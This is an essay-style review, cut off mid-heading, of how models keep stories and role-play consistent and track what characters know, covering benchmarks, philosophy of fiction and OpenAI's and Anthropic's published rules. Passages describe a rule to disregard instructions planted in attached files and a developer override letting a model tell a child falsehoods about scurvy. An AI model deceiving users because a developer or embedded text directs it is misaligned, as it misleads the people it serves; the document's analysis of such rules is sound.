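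Sclar and colleagues decide which beliefs hold in a story much as Lewis's Analysis 2 does, but they start from the readers' beliefs instead of those of the author's community. Unstated beliefs matter because many contradictions depend on them. Sclar and colleagues mention a familiar complaint about *Citizen Kane*, that Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film investigating his last word. These events contradict each other only if the viewer also assumes that nobody hears a man who dies alone.

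To create stories with known errors, the researchers started with human-written stories, mostly under 1,200 words. A model divided each story into three acts and picked a moderately important fact from the first. Another model rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false, and the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third. For example, a ship's doctor with a wooden leg in act one might run up the rigging on two good legs in act three. At least three people checked each result, and the researchers kept 207 altered stories and added 207 unaltered ones. They also made 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words.

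For comparison, nine undergraduates studying English judged 50 of the short stories. The table gives the share of stories that people and models classified correctly, and a stricter score that also required them to point to the contradictory sentences. The last row shows the score for always answering that there is no error.

| | Short stories: error or not | Short stories: error located | Long stories: error or not | Long stories: error located |
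|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium reasoning) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o (reasoning step by step) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories, but no model did much better than guessing on the longer ones. More reasoning often did not help. On short stories, o3-mini's stricter score fell from 0.52 with little reasoning to 0.47 with a lot. Some models also reported errors that weren't there because they applied real-world facts to the story, for example by treating magic in a fairy tale as a contradiction. Others mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency.

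Sclar and colleagues then asked several models to retell classic tales in a modern setting and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check on its answers, to find contradictions. It flagged 14% of the original tales, 27% of the retellings by the best model and 53% of those by the worst. In a similar test with summaries, it flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries. In one summary, a dragon is in a year-long sleep and then chases a prince, because the summary leaves out the part where the dragon's brothers wake him.

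The checker was right about only three quarters of the short stories in the main test, so some of these flags are false alarms. Others depend on taste. The researchers count it as an error when a horse talks in a modern retelling and nobody reacts, because horses don't talk in the modern world. But Khatun and Brown complained that models never wrote about a world where unicorns were ordinary. A talking horse that surprises nobody could be a mistake or part of the kind of world they wanted, depending on whether the rest of the story treats magic as normal.

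### How often do models forget what they wrote?

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of consistency in model-written stories, suggests that the best models of 2025 contradicted their own stories much less than weaker ones did. The researchers gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used another model, o4-mini, to search each story for 19 kinds of contradiction and quote the conflicting passages. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in his file but Robert Wilson on his identity card. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone, so the model has imported a real fact that the setting excludes.

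GPT-5 made the fewest errors, about 0.11 per 10,000 words, or roughly one for every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 0.31 per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.52, and the worst model, LongAlign-13B, made 3.66. The most common errors were about factual details and the timeline. Models made more errors when inventing a story from a minimal premise than when continuing or expanding an existing one, perhaps because they had to make up and keep track of more facts.

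The errors were more likely in passages where the model was less certain of the next word. Li and colleagues measured this in two Qwen models, using the probabilities the model uses to pick each token. When those probabilities are spread over many words, the preceding text does little to determine the next one. This may happen when a cook is asked how many barrels remain, even if the story gave the number ten pages earlier.

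The low error rates may understate how often the stories contradict themselves. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) explains that the released code for this test counts the kinds of error in a story, not the total number, so a character's eyes changing colour five times counts once. It adds that when a model checks a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, it cannot list every contradiction, so the number it reports grows much more slowly than the story. Even at 9,000 words, o4-mini may have missed many contradictions, given how badly the models tested by Sclar and colleagues did on stories less than a third as long.

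A long role-play can easily be longer than that. A user who cares how many barrels are left is better off keeping a list of such facts and repeating it to the model from time to time than asking it afterwards whether it has contradicted itself.

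## What changes when the story is a role-play?

A novelist alone decides the facts of a story, such as how many barrels of potatoes a ship carries. In a role-play, the user and the model decide them together, one message at a time, and neither can see what the other has in mind. Each also speaks for a character who knows less than they do. The model therefore has to judge who gets to decide each fact and avoid giving its character knowledge the character wouldn't have.

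### The ship sailed without lemons

The *common ground* of a conversation, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined it, is the information its participants presume they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example of Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, both know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. Her visit becomes common ground if she sends them one joint message instead. Similarly, a role-play platform may tell the model in hidden instructions that the first mate is a murderer. Even if the user has guessed this, it isn't common ground until somebody brings it into the story.

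Role-players do not believe that their ship exists, so their common ground can't consist of shared beliefs. In *Common Ground* (2002), Stalnaker developed a version of the idea based on *acceptance*, which means treating something as true for the purposes of the conversation. According to *Pragmatics*, a supplement in the same encyclopedia, the common ground grows when somebody asserts something and the others accept it. From then on, everyone can take it for granted.

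Suppose nobody has mentioned lemons yet, and the user writes that the captain cursed the agent in London who had sent them out without a single lemon. She is describing the captain's temper and takes the missing lemons for granted. The model can go along with this by having the doctor look for another remedy. Philosophers call this *accommodation*: a new claim stands because no participant objects. In *Bridging as Coercive Accommodation*, Bos, Buitelaar and Mineur credit the notion to a 1979 paper by Lewis. Once the model has accommodated the claim, the ship has no lemons. If the doctor then produces a bottle of lemon juice, he contradicts nothing she wrote, but he ignores her obvious point that the ship has no cure.

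The case is harder if the doctor took six lemons out of a locker two replies earlier. If the captain says in dialogue that there are no lemons, he may be wrong, and the doctor can show him the locker. If the user narrates that there are none, she has probably forgotten the six lemons or wants them gone. The model can often find an explanation that fits both messages. For example, the doctor may have bought the six himself, and they may since have gone mouldy. If nothing fits, the user's latest version should usually win, because the story is for her.

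Silence is weak evidence that somebody has accepted a claim. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* cites a description of common ground as "mutual absence of doubt" and treats speakers' assumptions about what they share as revisable if a later reply counts against them. Suppose the model writes that the ship is from Nantucket, and the user then describes a storm. She may have accepted that detail or not noticed it. If she later mentions the ship's London owners, the model should drop the detail without arguing that she had agreed to it.

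Accommodation, or accepting what a speaker takes for granted, is riskier outside the story. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, warns that a claim taken for granted can easily add misinformation to what both sides of a conversation accept as true. If a schoolchild pauses the role-play to ask *why* foul air causes scurvy, the model should correct the assumption before it answers.

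### A page that nobody read

Walton treats fiction as make-believe with props, and in a typed role-play the main prop is the text. Suppose a platform supplies ten pages of notes about the ship, and the page about stores says that rats ate all the lemons in the first week. The user never opens the notes, and the software drops that page from the model's input because the conversation has grown too long. Is it true in the story that rats ate the lemons?

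On Walton's theory it is, because a prop counts even if no player knows about it. Semeijn shows how odd this can be by adding ducklings to Walton's game, in which stumps count as bears. Two boys must touch every bear to paralyse it before some ducklings cross the garden. They miss a stump behind a bush, congratulate each other and stop playing. On Walton's theory, the last bear slaughters the ducklings and the boys never find out. Semeijn reports that most people are at least unsure about this result. Under the alternative she explores, where only commonly believed props count, the ducklings survive, and the rats never touched the lemons.

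Common belief requires more than two people believing the same thing. Gregory and Eric may both see the last stump, and Gregory may even notice that Eric has seen it, but the stump is not a bear in their game until they openly acknowledge it. Role-players often rely on a similar rule when they both let a small mistake pass. If the first mate's name changes from Harris to Harrison and neither participant mentions it, the crew in the story need not wonder why his name changed.

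A defender of Walton can point out that when the boys find the stump halfway through the game, they say the bear was there all along. Semeijn accounts for this by allowing truth in a game to change retroactively. Before the discovery it is true that there is no bear behind the bush, and afterwards it is true that there always was one. Similarly, if the user finds the page about the rats and brings it up, it becomes true that the rats ate the lemons in the first week, although the story contained no such event before. But if the doctor has already fed a lemon to a patient, the scene that both participants remember has a better claim to being true in the story than a page neither had read.

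Semeijn explores this theory without fully endorsing it, and she leaves open whether common acceptance could replace common belief. Acceptance would suit a role-play with a model, because we could then say what is true in the game without first deciding whether the model has beliefs.

### Facts that players invent

In live role-play, people act out their characters in person, usually from written character sheets. In *Constructing Truth in LARP Writing*, Xavid advises game writers that an organiser's "right answer" is worthless if it never reaches the players. In practice, what the players collectively believe is what counts. A fact on one player's sheet therefore carries less weight than one in a document that everybody receives, and facts that players make up about their own pasts carry even less. Xavid welcomes such inventions because they make conversation more natural, but wants writers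 to give players enough background to invent things that fit.

A gap in the background can also mislead a player. Suppose some characters are investigating how the last king died, and the setting document does not mention his death. A player asked about it may try to help by saying he died of a fever, which ruins the mystery. Xavid's solution is to tell everyone that the details of the king's death are not generally known. This should work for models too, since a model asked why the previous surgeon left the ship will also invent a reason. If the user's notes say that nobody aboard knows why, the sailors can gossip about it without establishing an answer.

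Xavid also warns that players stop accepting a stated fact if events don't support it. If the world's greatest swordswoman keeps losing fights, other players will forget her reputation or suspect she is an impostor. Similarly, if a user introduces a doctor as the best surgeon in the fleet but all his patients die, the user could reasonably conclude that the model has made him a fraud.

### Who stole the lemons?

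The organiser of a mystery needs facts that the players do not know yet. If he fixes too many of them early, the players may stray from his plot, and he then has to force them back or let the story stall. Gwern Branwen's *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning* proposes a solution for language models. A *retcon*, short for retroactive continuity, is a later addition that changes what earlier events meant.

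Under this proposal, canon contains only what the player has seen, said, done, inferred or been told. Everything else is provisional. At intervals, the model invents several new explanations of the story so far and continues each into a possible future. It scores them on qualities such as coherence, the player's freedom and how few absurd coincidences they need. It then writes the background of the best one on a short card and discards the future plot. Branwen thinks that if the model kept the plot, it would treat every trivial event as a clue to the ending it had planned.

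He warns against revising too freely, as when a mystery game keeps changing the culprit after the player has inspected the clues. He therefore proposes a *commitment budget*, under which what the player has observed is fixed. A hidden fact is easy to change while nothing depends on it, but becomes harder to change as it produces visible consequences.

Suppose somebody on the whaler has stolen six lemons. At first the thief could be the cook, the mate or the carpenter, and the model can freely switch between them. Then the user, playing the captain, finds lemon peel in the carpenter's tool chest and learns that the mate was aloft all night. The model could still make the mate guilty, without contradicting anything in the story, by giving him an accomplice who planted the peel. But the user has ruled out the mate because of his alibi, and her reasoning was pointless if the model picks a new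 thief whenever she gets close. The model therefore has to preserve what the clues were evidence for, as well as avoid contradictions.

To do that, it has to decide who the thief is and record the name, which it could do on the card. However, Branwen reports no tests of the method and did not know of anyone who had tried it with a language model. He says its main drawback is the amount of computing it needs. A more serious one may be that a model has to judge whether a long story is coherent, which the models in the tests described earlier did badly.

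The model must also keep the card secret. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a model narrating *Toy Story* was told that Woody did not yet know about Buzz Lightyear. It wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear", revealing Buzz by denying that he was there. A narrator who remarks that nobody suspected the carpenter makes the same mistake.

### When to ask and when to assume

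People often check that they have understood each other. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to check, and often assumed a shared understanding instead. Newer models may ask more often. But a role-play would be tedious if the model checked every detail, and many users enjoy being surprised.

A model can safely assume details the user could correct in a few words, such as the weather or the colour of the doctor's coat. If much will depend on an assumption, the model should mention it early. If it assumes the doctor is a Londoner, saying so in the first reply lets the user object at once. Forty replies later, she might already have given him a childhood in Boston, which the new detail would contradict.

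It is better for the model to ask the user before doing something that would be hard to take back, such as killing her captain's brother, or something she would expect to decide herself, such as revealing that her captain once sold a crew into slavery. It is also worth asking when her request has two readings that lead to very different stories. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to play Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, and then asks about current politics. That user may want a Monroe whose knowledge stops in 1962 or one who comments on the news, and the paper suggests that models could ask which.

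The model can often ask about a missing detail without leaving the story. If the model, playing the doctor, says, "Captain, what did we take aboard at Hobart?", the user can decide what the ship carries by answering as the captain.

### Characters who know the rest of the story

Once the participants have settled a fact, the model still has to decide which characters know it. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, studied two ways this goes wrong. A character may know something from another fictional world. When they asked a model playing Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock had influenced him, it went along with the friendship, although Spock belongs to *Star Trek*. A character may also know something too early. In a scene set after Hiccup's first day of dragon training in *How to Train Your Dragon*, another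 trainee already called him their fearless leader.

The RoleFact method edits the character's reply before the user sees it. A model first drafts a reply using relevant passages from the script, then splits the draft into individual claims. It keeps any claim that the passages support. It judges each of the other claims several times and keeps those it rates as true in the story in at least 60% of attempts. Finally, it rewrites the reply without the claims it rejected.

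The study used models now several generations old. With GPT-3.5, RoleFact raised the share of supported claims from 61% to 72% on questions designed to trick the character. In interviews tied to a particular scene, claims that showed knowledge of later events fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per hundred replies. Removing every claim that the script passages did not support was less successful. Characters were more accurate than in the unedited replies, but a model often remembers a famous story correctly, so this method also removed correct claims and left the characters with less to say.

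Some of the remaining errors probably come from the second check, which tests whether a claim is true in the story. Hiccup does become a leader, so a claim about his leadership could pass even when he has barely started training. For the trick questions, Sadeq and colleagues also assumed that characters know everything in their own story. Both choices confuse what a character knows with what is true in the story. *Staying In Character* (2026), a test based on eight novels, separates the two better. Each of its 4,386 questions includes the option "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge", and a model fails if it gives the right answer about something its character has not yet learned.

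### Marie Curie and the 46th president

Historical figures raise the same problem, but their date of death limits what they could have known. Bai and colleagues asked models to play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, then asked them about American presidents. They used three measures. The *abstention rate* is the share of replies in which the character declines to answer or says that they can't know. The *answer rate* is the share that give an answer, and *conditional accuracy* is the share of correct answers among replies that do not abstain. One reply can count as both an abstention and an answer.

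Bai and colleagues expected a character to answer every question about the years before their death and none about the years after it. On questions about later presidents, a small Llama model abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%. Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1 nano abstained less than 3% of the time. Llama also gave an answer to 93.8% of these questions, sometimes right after abstaining. When it played Marie Curie, who died in 1934, it said she did not know who the 46th president was, but that her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, had just told her it was Joe Biden.

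Their instructions explain some of this. They told the model to play the character and output only the answer, without saying what year it was or whether the character knew that she had died. She may be speaking from before her death, or as a ghost who knows what has happened since. Bai and colleagues accept that users may want either. When they gave the models the year of death and told them to decline questions about anything later, abstention rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma. These instructions still asked for only the answer, so the main problem seems to have been the lack of a clear rule.

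Role-play also made the models worse at questions they should have answered. Without a role, all four named every president correctly. In character, conditional accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano, but barely changed for Claude. The stricter instructions lowered it by another 6.5 points for Llama and another 8.1 for Gemma. Bai and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of dates became less accurate during role-play, and suggest that this caused the errors.

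A second test is harder to interpret. Asked whether an artwork came out in a given year, Llama was right 85% of the time without a role and 38.6% of the time with one. If half the correct answers were "yes", random guessing would have scored higher, so some of the drop may come from a tendency to give the same answer in character. The models are also small or old by the standards of 2026. Adding a date and an explicit rule greatly improved the models' behaviour. The 1840 doctor already has a date, so a user would mostly need to add the rule.

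### Speech that the doctor cannot understand

A date does not help the model decide which secrets a character knows within a scene. Suppose two sailors say in Spanish, in front of the doctor, that they have hidden lemons in the sail locker. The model playing the doctor understands them, but the doctor speaks no Spanish. If the captain asks what the sailors said, the doctor should reply that he doesn't know.

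Zhang (2026) tested 480 scenes of this kind in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. For example, the twin of the whaling scene might have potatoes in the galley. Zhang counted how often replies named the object or place from their own scene, then subtracted how often they named the one from the twin to remove lucky guesses. A score of 100 points would mean that every character revealed the secret from its own scene and none named the twin's.

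Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 points when the character did not know the language being spoken and 72 when the character could not hear the speech. Yet when Zhang asked the models outside the role whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. One model wrote a character who complained that he couldn't understand a word, then mentioned the parking lot where the object was.

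Most leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9 at most. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the scene only listed the character's languages, but 3 when it was allowed to reason for longer. These models still used the information in about 99% of replies when the character was allowed to know it, so their low scores did not come from avoiding the information altogether.

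Good results in one format did not always carry over to another. When Zhang changed the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet's from 0.5 to 13. For the open model Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout raised the score from 0 to 62. The scenes were short and contained one hidden fact each, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle a role-play with ten characters and a hundred secrets.

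Zhang suggests that models pick up the habit from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader. One result fits this explanation. When the open models wrote the character's line as the author of the scene, they revealed the secret almost as often as they did in role-play.

The most reliable remedy was to hide the secret from the model. Software replaced each event with what the character could observe. On the whaler, that would be two sailors saying something in Spanish. This cut the open models' average from 61 points to zero in a second set of scenes. The method works in a game that runs each character separately and records who can hear what. In an ordinary chat, one model narrates the whole ship, so the location of the lemons can't be hidden from it. The model can instead list what the doctor perceives and understands before writing his line. Making this list reduced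 the problem by 65% on average, but failed whenever the model included the secret in it.

### Does the model believe the doctor?

A doctor in a story who blames foul air for scurvy is supposed to be wrong, but playing him shouldn't make the model wrong too, since the user may stop the story and ask for the truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether it does in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five general types from a period.

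For each character, they collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They compared these with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected, such as, for Darwin, that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both kinds are false, any difference between them should come from the role.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked inside the models using *truth probes*, the kind of true/false classifier described in the previous section, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also tested behaviour by having the model state one of the character's false beliefs, replying "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and checking whether it stood by the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from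 it.

Instructions alone made Llama 3.3 70B, the main model, identify as the character every time, but they barely changed how it represented the truth. Further training on 300 answers in the character's voice made it more convincing, yet moved the character's false beliefs only 0.05 towards true. After this training, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. When a statement was true and the character would also have believed it, the model defended it 65% of the time, so it was not simply giving way whenever a user objected. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published separately, the model's Darwin asserts the aether theory, then admits when challenged that he is no physicist and withdraws the claim without leaving the role.

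Open Character Training, a more intensive method, had a larger effect. It trains a model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then on the character's reflections about himself. This training moved the false beliefs 0.12 towards true, and the model defended them 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. Training on harmful advice, discussed in a later section, moved some false claims even further.

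These results suggest that a model told to play the whaling doctor treats foul air as the cause of scurvy only for the purposes of the story, which is close to acceptance in Stalnaker's sense. The model should still be able to give the correct answer when the user asks for it. Developers who train a model intensively to be one character have more reason to check that it can.

The probes may measure how plausible or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. A theory that educated people once held may sound more plausible than one they rejected. The probe scores predicted which claims the model would defend, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21.

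The behavioural tests have a different weakness, because the study usually kept the character's instructions in place during testing. After Open Character Training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, but a good actor playing Darwin would also deny that continents drift. A better test would remove the instructions, tell the model that the story is over and ask it what causes scurvy.

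## What do published rules for AI models say about fiction and role-play?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have each published a long document about how their models should behave. Neither document has a rule for deciding which unstated facts are true in a story, such as whether the ship in the whaling scene carries lemons. The closest general rules are about honesty, harm and whose instructions count.

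This section discusses the version of the *Model Spec* (2025) that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes, including principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and clearer guidance on false premises in August 2026. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior", but according to the 2025 text, released models do not yet fully follow it.

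OpenAI's closest thing to a rule about unstated facts is an example in which a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure. OpenAI counts "You should ask her" as a mistake because it unnecessarily assumes that the nurse is a woman. The model can avoid the pronoun in an ordinary answer by writing "your nurse", but it will usually have to choose one in a novel, where the nurse may appear in every chapter.

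### Who can override a rule

OpenAI gives each rule and instruction one of five levels of authority, with the highest first:

1. *Root* rules come from OpenAI, and nothing in a conversation can change them.
2. *System* rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users.
3. *Developer* instructions come from companies that build their own products on the model.
4. *User* instructions come from the person in the conversation.
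5. *Guidelines* are defaults that can give way to context alone.

The Spec also contains default rules at the developer and user levels, which only an explicit instruction can override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called an earlier version of this system "deontological", meaning that it works by rules and ranks instead of by weighing consequences.

A user can override a guideline without mentioning it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. This overrides the guideline against swearing because realistic pirates swear. Readers make a similar inference when they assume that the dragon Scrulch breathes fire, even if the story doesn't say so.

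The levels also help when participants disagree about the story. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, which supports following the user's latest version of events. But a developer outranks a user. If a game's hidden instructions make the first mate a murderer and the user narrates that he is innocent, the model should keep him guilty, at least if the developer's plot depends on it.

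The mate can deny the murder in character. If the user steps outside the story and asks who did it, the model should decline to answer, because OpenAI prefers refusing to lying when a model has to protect confidential instructions.

By default, OpenAI gives no authority to quoted text or attached files, which the model should treat as information. For example, the model can learn from an attached character sheet that a captain is deaf, but it should disregard any instruction in the sheet to ignore the developer.

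### Why a story is not a lie

OpenAI's rule against lying is a user-level default, so context alone cannot override it. This seems to be a problem for fiction, because someone who asks for a story about a whaler has not explicitly told the model to lie, yet most of the story's sentences will be false.

OpenAI's rules don't count fiction as lying. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for invented government statistics, and the model makes up an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI comments that "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". Its rule on accuracy has a similar exception for creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning.

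Readers can expect some sentences in a story to be true and others to be invented. They don't expect the ship's doctor to have existed, but many would believe a narrator who mentions that the law required Nantucket whalers to carry a surgeon, which is false. If the model made an honest mistake, it did not lie, because OpenAI defines lying as intentional. Whether it broke the accuracy rule depends on how much truth a reasonable user expects from historical fiction. OpenAI does not specify this, and a schoolchild probably expects more than a novelist does.

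Other rules encourage invention. OpenAI tells the model not to impose an objective point of view on role-play or creative work, so a story can take the captain's side against his crew. Under a guideline on creativity, the model should take some risks and surprise the user, though not at the expense of truthfulness. That condition makes sense for an advertisement, where customers rely on the price, but in a ghost story it can sensibly apply only to facts that readers might believe about the real world.

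### The musket and the Duke of Wellington

Some writers want a model to be strict about certain facts and relaxed about others in the same story. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, objected to a default against saying anything untrue, even with an exception for users who clearly ask for fiction, because the reader thought it would make a model less creative and less willing to speculate. The comment was about a stricter wording than OpenAI's, but the reader's example is a problem for any rule that holds every fact in a story to the same standard.

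The commenter imagines writing historical fiction about a battle. The writer would want to be told that a soldier can't reload his musket lying down, but would rather not be told that the Duke of Wellington was really at the other end of the field at that moment. Lewis's ranking of worlds gives a similar result, because how muskets and bodies work matters more to closeness than where one man stood. But the commenter adds that a writer who cared about the timing of the battle and wanted magic in it might prefer the opposite.

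So the right response depends on what the writer is trying to do, and the model often has to guess. When a user asks about colleges in "Rochester", OpenAI wants the model to answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if the user meant another one. A model could handle the battle the same way, by putting the duke where the plot requires and adding one line after the scene about where he really was.

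A model should not point out every small departure from history. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says that Massachusetts is her favourite state, and considers it condescending to reply that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth. A novelist who has deliberately moved Wellington half a mile may also find a correction condescending.

When a user asks for one specific change to a text, OpenAI wants the model to leave everything else alone. The Spec illustrates this with computer code that contains a bug. If software will use the output directly, the model should leave the bug in without comment, but in a chat it should point the bug out. By the same reasoning, a model asked to correct the spelling in a battle scene should leave the soldier lying down with his musket and mention the problem separately.

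### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so Claude is not lying when it argues an assigned side or plays a part in a role-play the user has set up. OpenAI gets a similar result with a test based on what the user reasonably expects. The two tests can give different answers when a narrator states something as historical fact, because the sentence is not Claude's own claim but the reader may still believe it.

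Anthropic also allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes this clear. Anthropic gives the example of explaining what a religious teaching means to believers, which does not imply that Claude endorses it. By the same reasoning, Claude can explain what a horoscope means to astrologers, but that would not be enough for a user who wants to know what will really happen to her.

OpenAI's closest example is about the tooth fairy. When a user asks whether she is real, OpenAI wants the model to reply that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. It reasons that the user may be trying things out, or may be a parent listening with a child. The reply contains no false statement, but it is evasive, and OpenAI elsewhere counts deliberately withholding an important fact as a kind of lie. The evasion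 does little harm here, but it could do more in an answer about a horoscope.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers give a model a different name and personality. In OpenAI's example, a developer wants to hide that a bot called Fred runs on GPT-4. When a user asks whether it does, the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. Anthropic lets Claude decline to reveal which model a product uses, but Claude may not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Claude can therefore play a ship's doctor who tells the captain he was born in Bristol, but it has to leave the role if the user seriously asks whether a person is typing.

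Anthropic compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same whatever part he plays. The comparison fits the whaling doctor, since an actor can deliver the speech about foul air and be just as willing to give a sick colleague good advice offstage.

### Limits that still apply inside a story

OpenAI's Model Spec generally bans erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for contexts such as science, history and art. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the approved reply keeps the tension and leaves out the explicit detail. Asking for a story is therefore not enough to qualify for the artistic exception, and the Spec does not say what else a writer would have to show. The ban is a system-level rule, which OpenAI can relax for particular products, and the company says it is exploring how to do so for adults.

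OpenAI's root rules are stricter. They ban sexual content involving minors, whether fictional or real, and precise instructions for making methamphetamine, even for historical purposes, though the model may give a general overview. The model can therefore help a novelist write about a character who runs a drug laboratory, but it should not give quantities or temperatures that would work in a real one. Anthropic relies more on judgement, and asks Claude to weigh the value of a realistic crime story against the chance that somebody will use the details.

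A story can also have real effects if the model can use software. Suppose the model has access to a user's email account, and the user, playing the captain, says "Send my letter to the owners". OpenAI tells models to act as if their actions have real consequences unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise, even if they are probably in a simulation. The model should therefore write a letter in the story without using her email account.

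### Younger users and companion chatbots

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles that instruct the model to refuse sexualised or violent "immersive roleplay" with users aged 13 to 17, according to its release notes. OpenAI's announcement also lists romantic role-play among the subjects that need extra care. *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, a summary on the marketing site ContentGrip, reports that the ban on first-person romantic or sexual role-play holds even when the prompt is fictional, historical or educational. It adds that OpenAI uses a model to predict which accounts belong to teenagers.

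What counts as violent role-play is less clear. A fifteen-year-old playing the captain of a whaler will harpoon whales and may face a mutiny, as in adventure novels that schools assign. The word "immersive" suggests that OpenAI is more concerned about acting out violence than about reading it. A cautious model could keep the mutiny but narrate it briefly, without asking the user to describe stabbing the mate.

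Some laws now also affect role-play. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake such a chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, provide a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. The app can display this reminder itself, so the chatbot doesn't have to break character. The law exempts video-game characters that can only talk about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health or sex.

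These rules govern who may take part in certain stories and when the company has to interrupt them. They don't affect what is true on the ship.

### The doctor is asked a medical question

The two companies' rules agree about most questions that a user could ask the ship's doctor. If the user plays a sailor and asks why the sailor's gums are bleeding, the doctor can blame foul air. She has no reason to expect a true answer from the doctor, and the model is not making a sincere assertion.

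If she stops the story and asks why foul air causes scurvy, both companies want the model to answer truthfully. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that the earth is flat. The model mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up. If the user insists, the model stands by the consensus without trying to persuade them. A model following that example would explain that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, and would not lecture her if she preferred the older theory.

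A real question asked in character is harder to handle. Suppose her sailor says that his gums have bled since morning and asks whether to take another warfarin tablet. Warfarin is a blood thinner that did not exist in 1840, so she may well be asking about herself, and an extra tablet could make the bleeding worse. Under OpenAI's root rules, the model should avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong, and should suggest safety precautions. Anthropic wants Claude to give basic safety information when somebody's life is at risk, whatever a developer has told it. Under either document, the model should drop the role, tell her not to take an extra tablet, and urge her to get medical advice at once.

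The documents differ most clearly when a developer tells the model to defend the foul-air theory even outside the story. OpenAI lets developers explicitly override its rule against lying and says the model should comply with their requests "without trying to police the truth". It warns that misleading people may break its usage policies, and its root rules would still apply if the user were ill. But if a healthy schoolchild asked what causes scurvy, OpenAI's October 2025 text appears to let the model answer that foul air does. Anthropic lets a developer stop Claude from discussing a subject, but wants Claude to basically never lie to the people it talks to. Claude could decline to answer the child's question but could not sincerely tell her that foul air causes scurvy.

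## Does fictional framing change a model's safety behaviour?

Under the reality principle, real chemistry, medicine and law apply in a story unless the story changes them. Accurate details in the story are therefore accurate outside it too, and a reader can use them without stopping the story to ask whether they are true.

Applying facts from a story to real life usually does no harm. Suppose a user has been living on toast and noodles and her gums are sore. In her role-play, the ship's doctor treats a sailor's scurvy with lemon juice. She notices the resemblance and buys a bag of oranges. The vitamin C in lemon juice cures scurvy in reality as well as in the story, so the oranges will help her if she is short of it. But she has also taken her diagnosis from the story, where it applied only to the sailor. It may be wrong for her, since sore gums are much more often a sign of gum disease.

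Eating oranges by mistake does little harm, but anyone who copied a real dose of calomel could get mercury poisoning. A fantasy setting gives only partial protection. Nobody can copy a cure made from the blood of Scrulch the dragon, but an ordinary poison in the same castle works as it does in real life.

### What readers remember from stories

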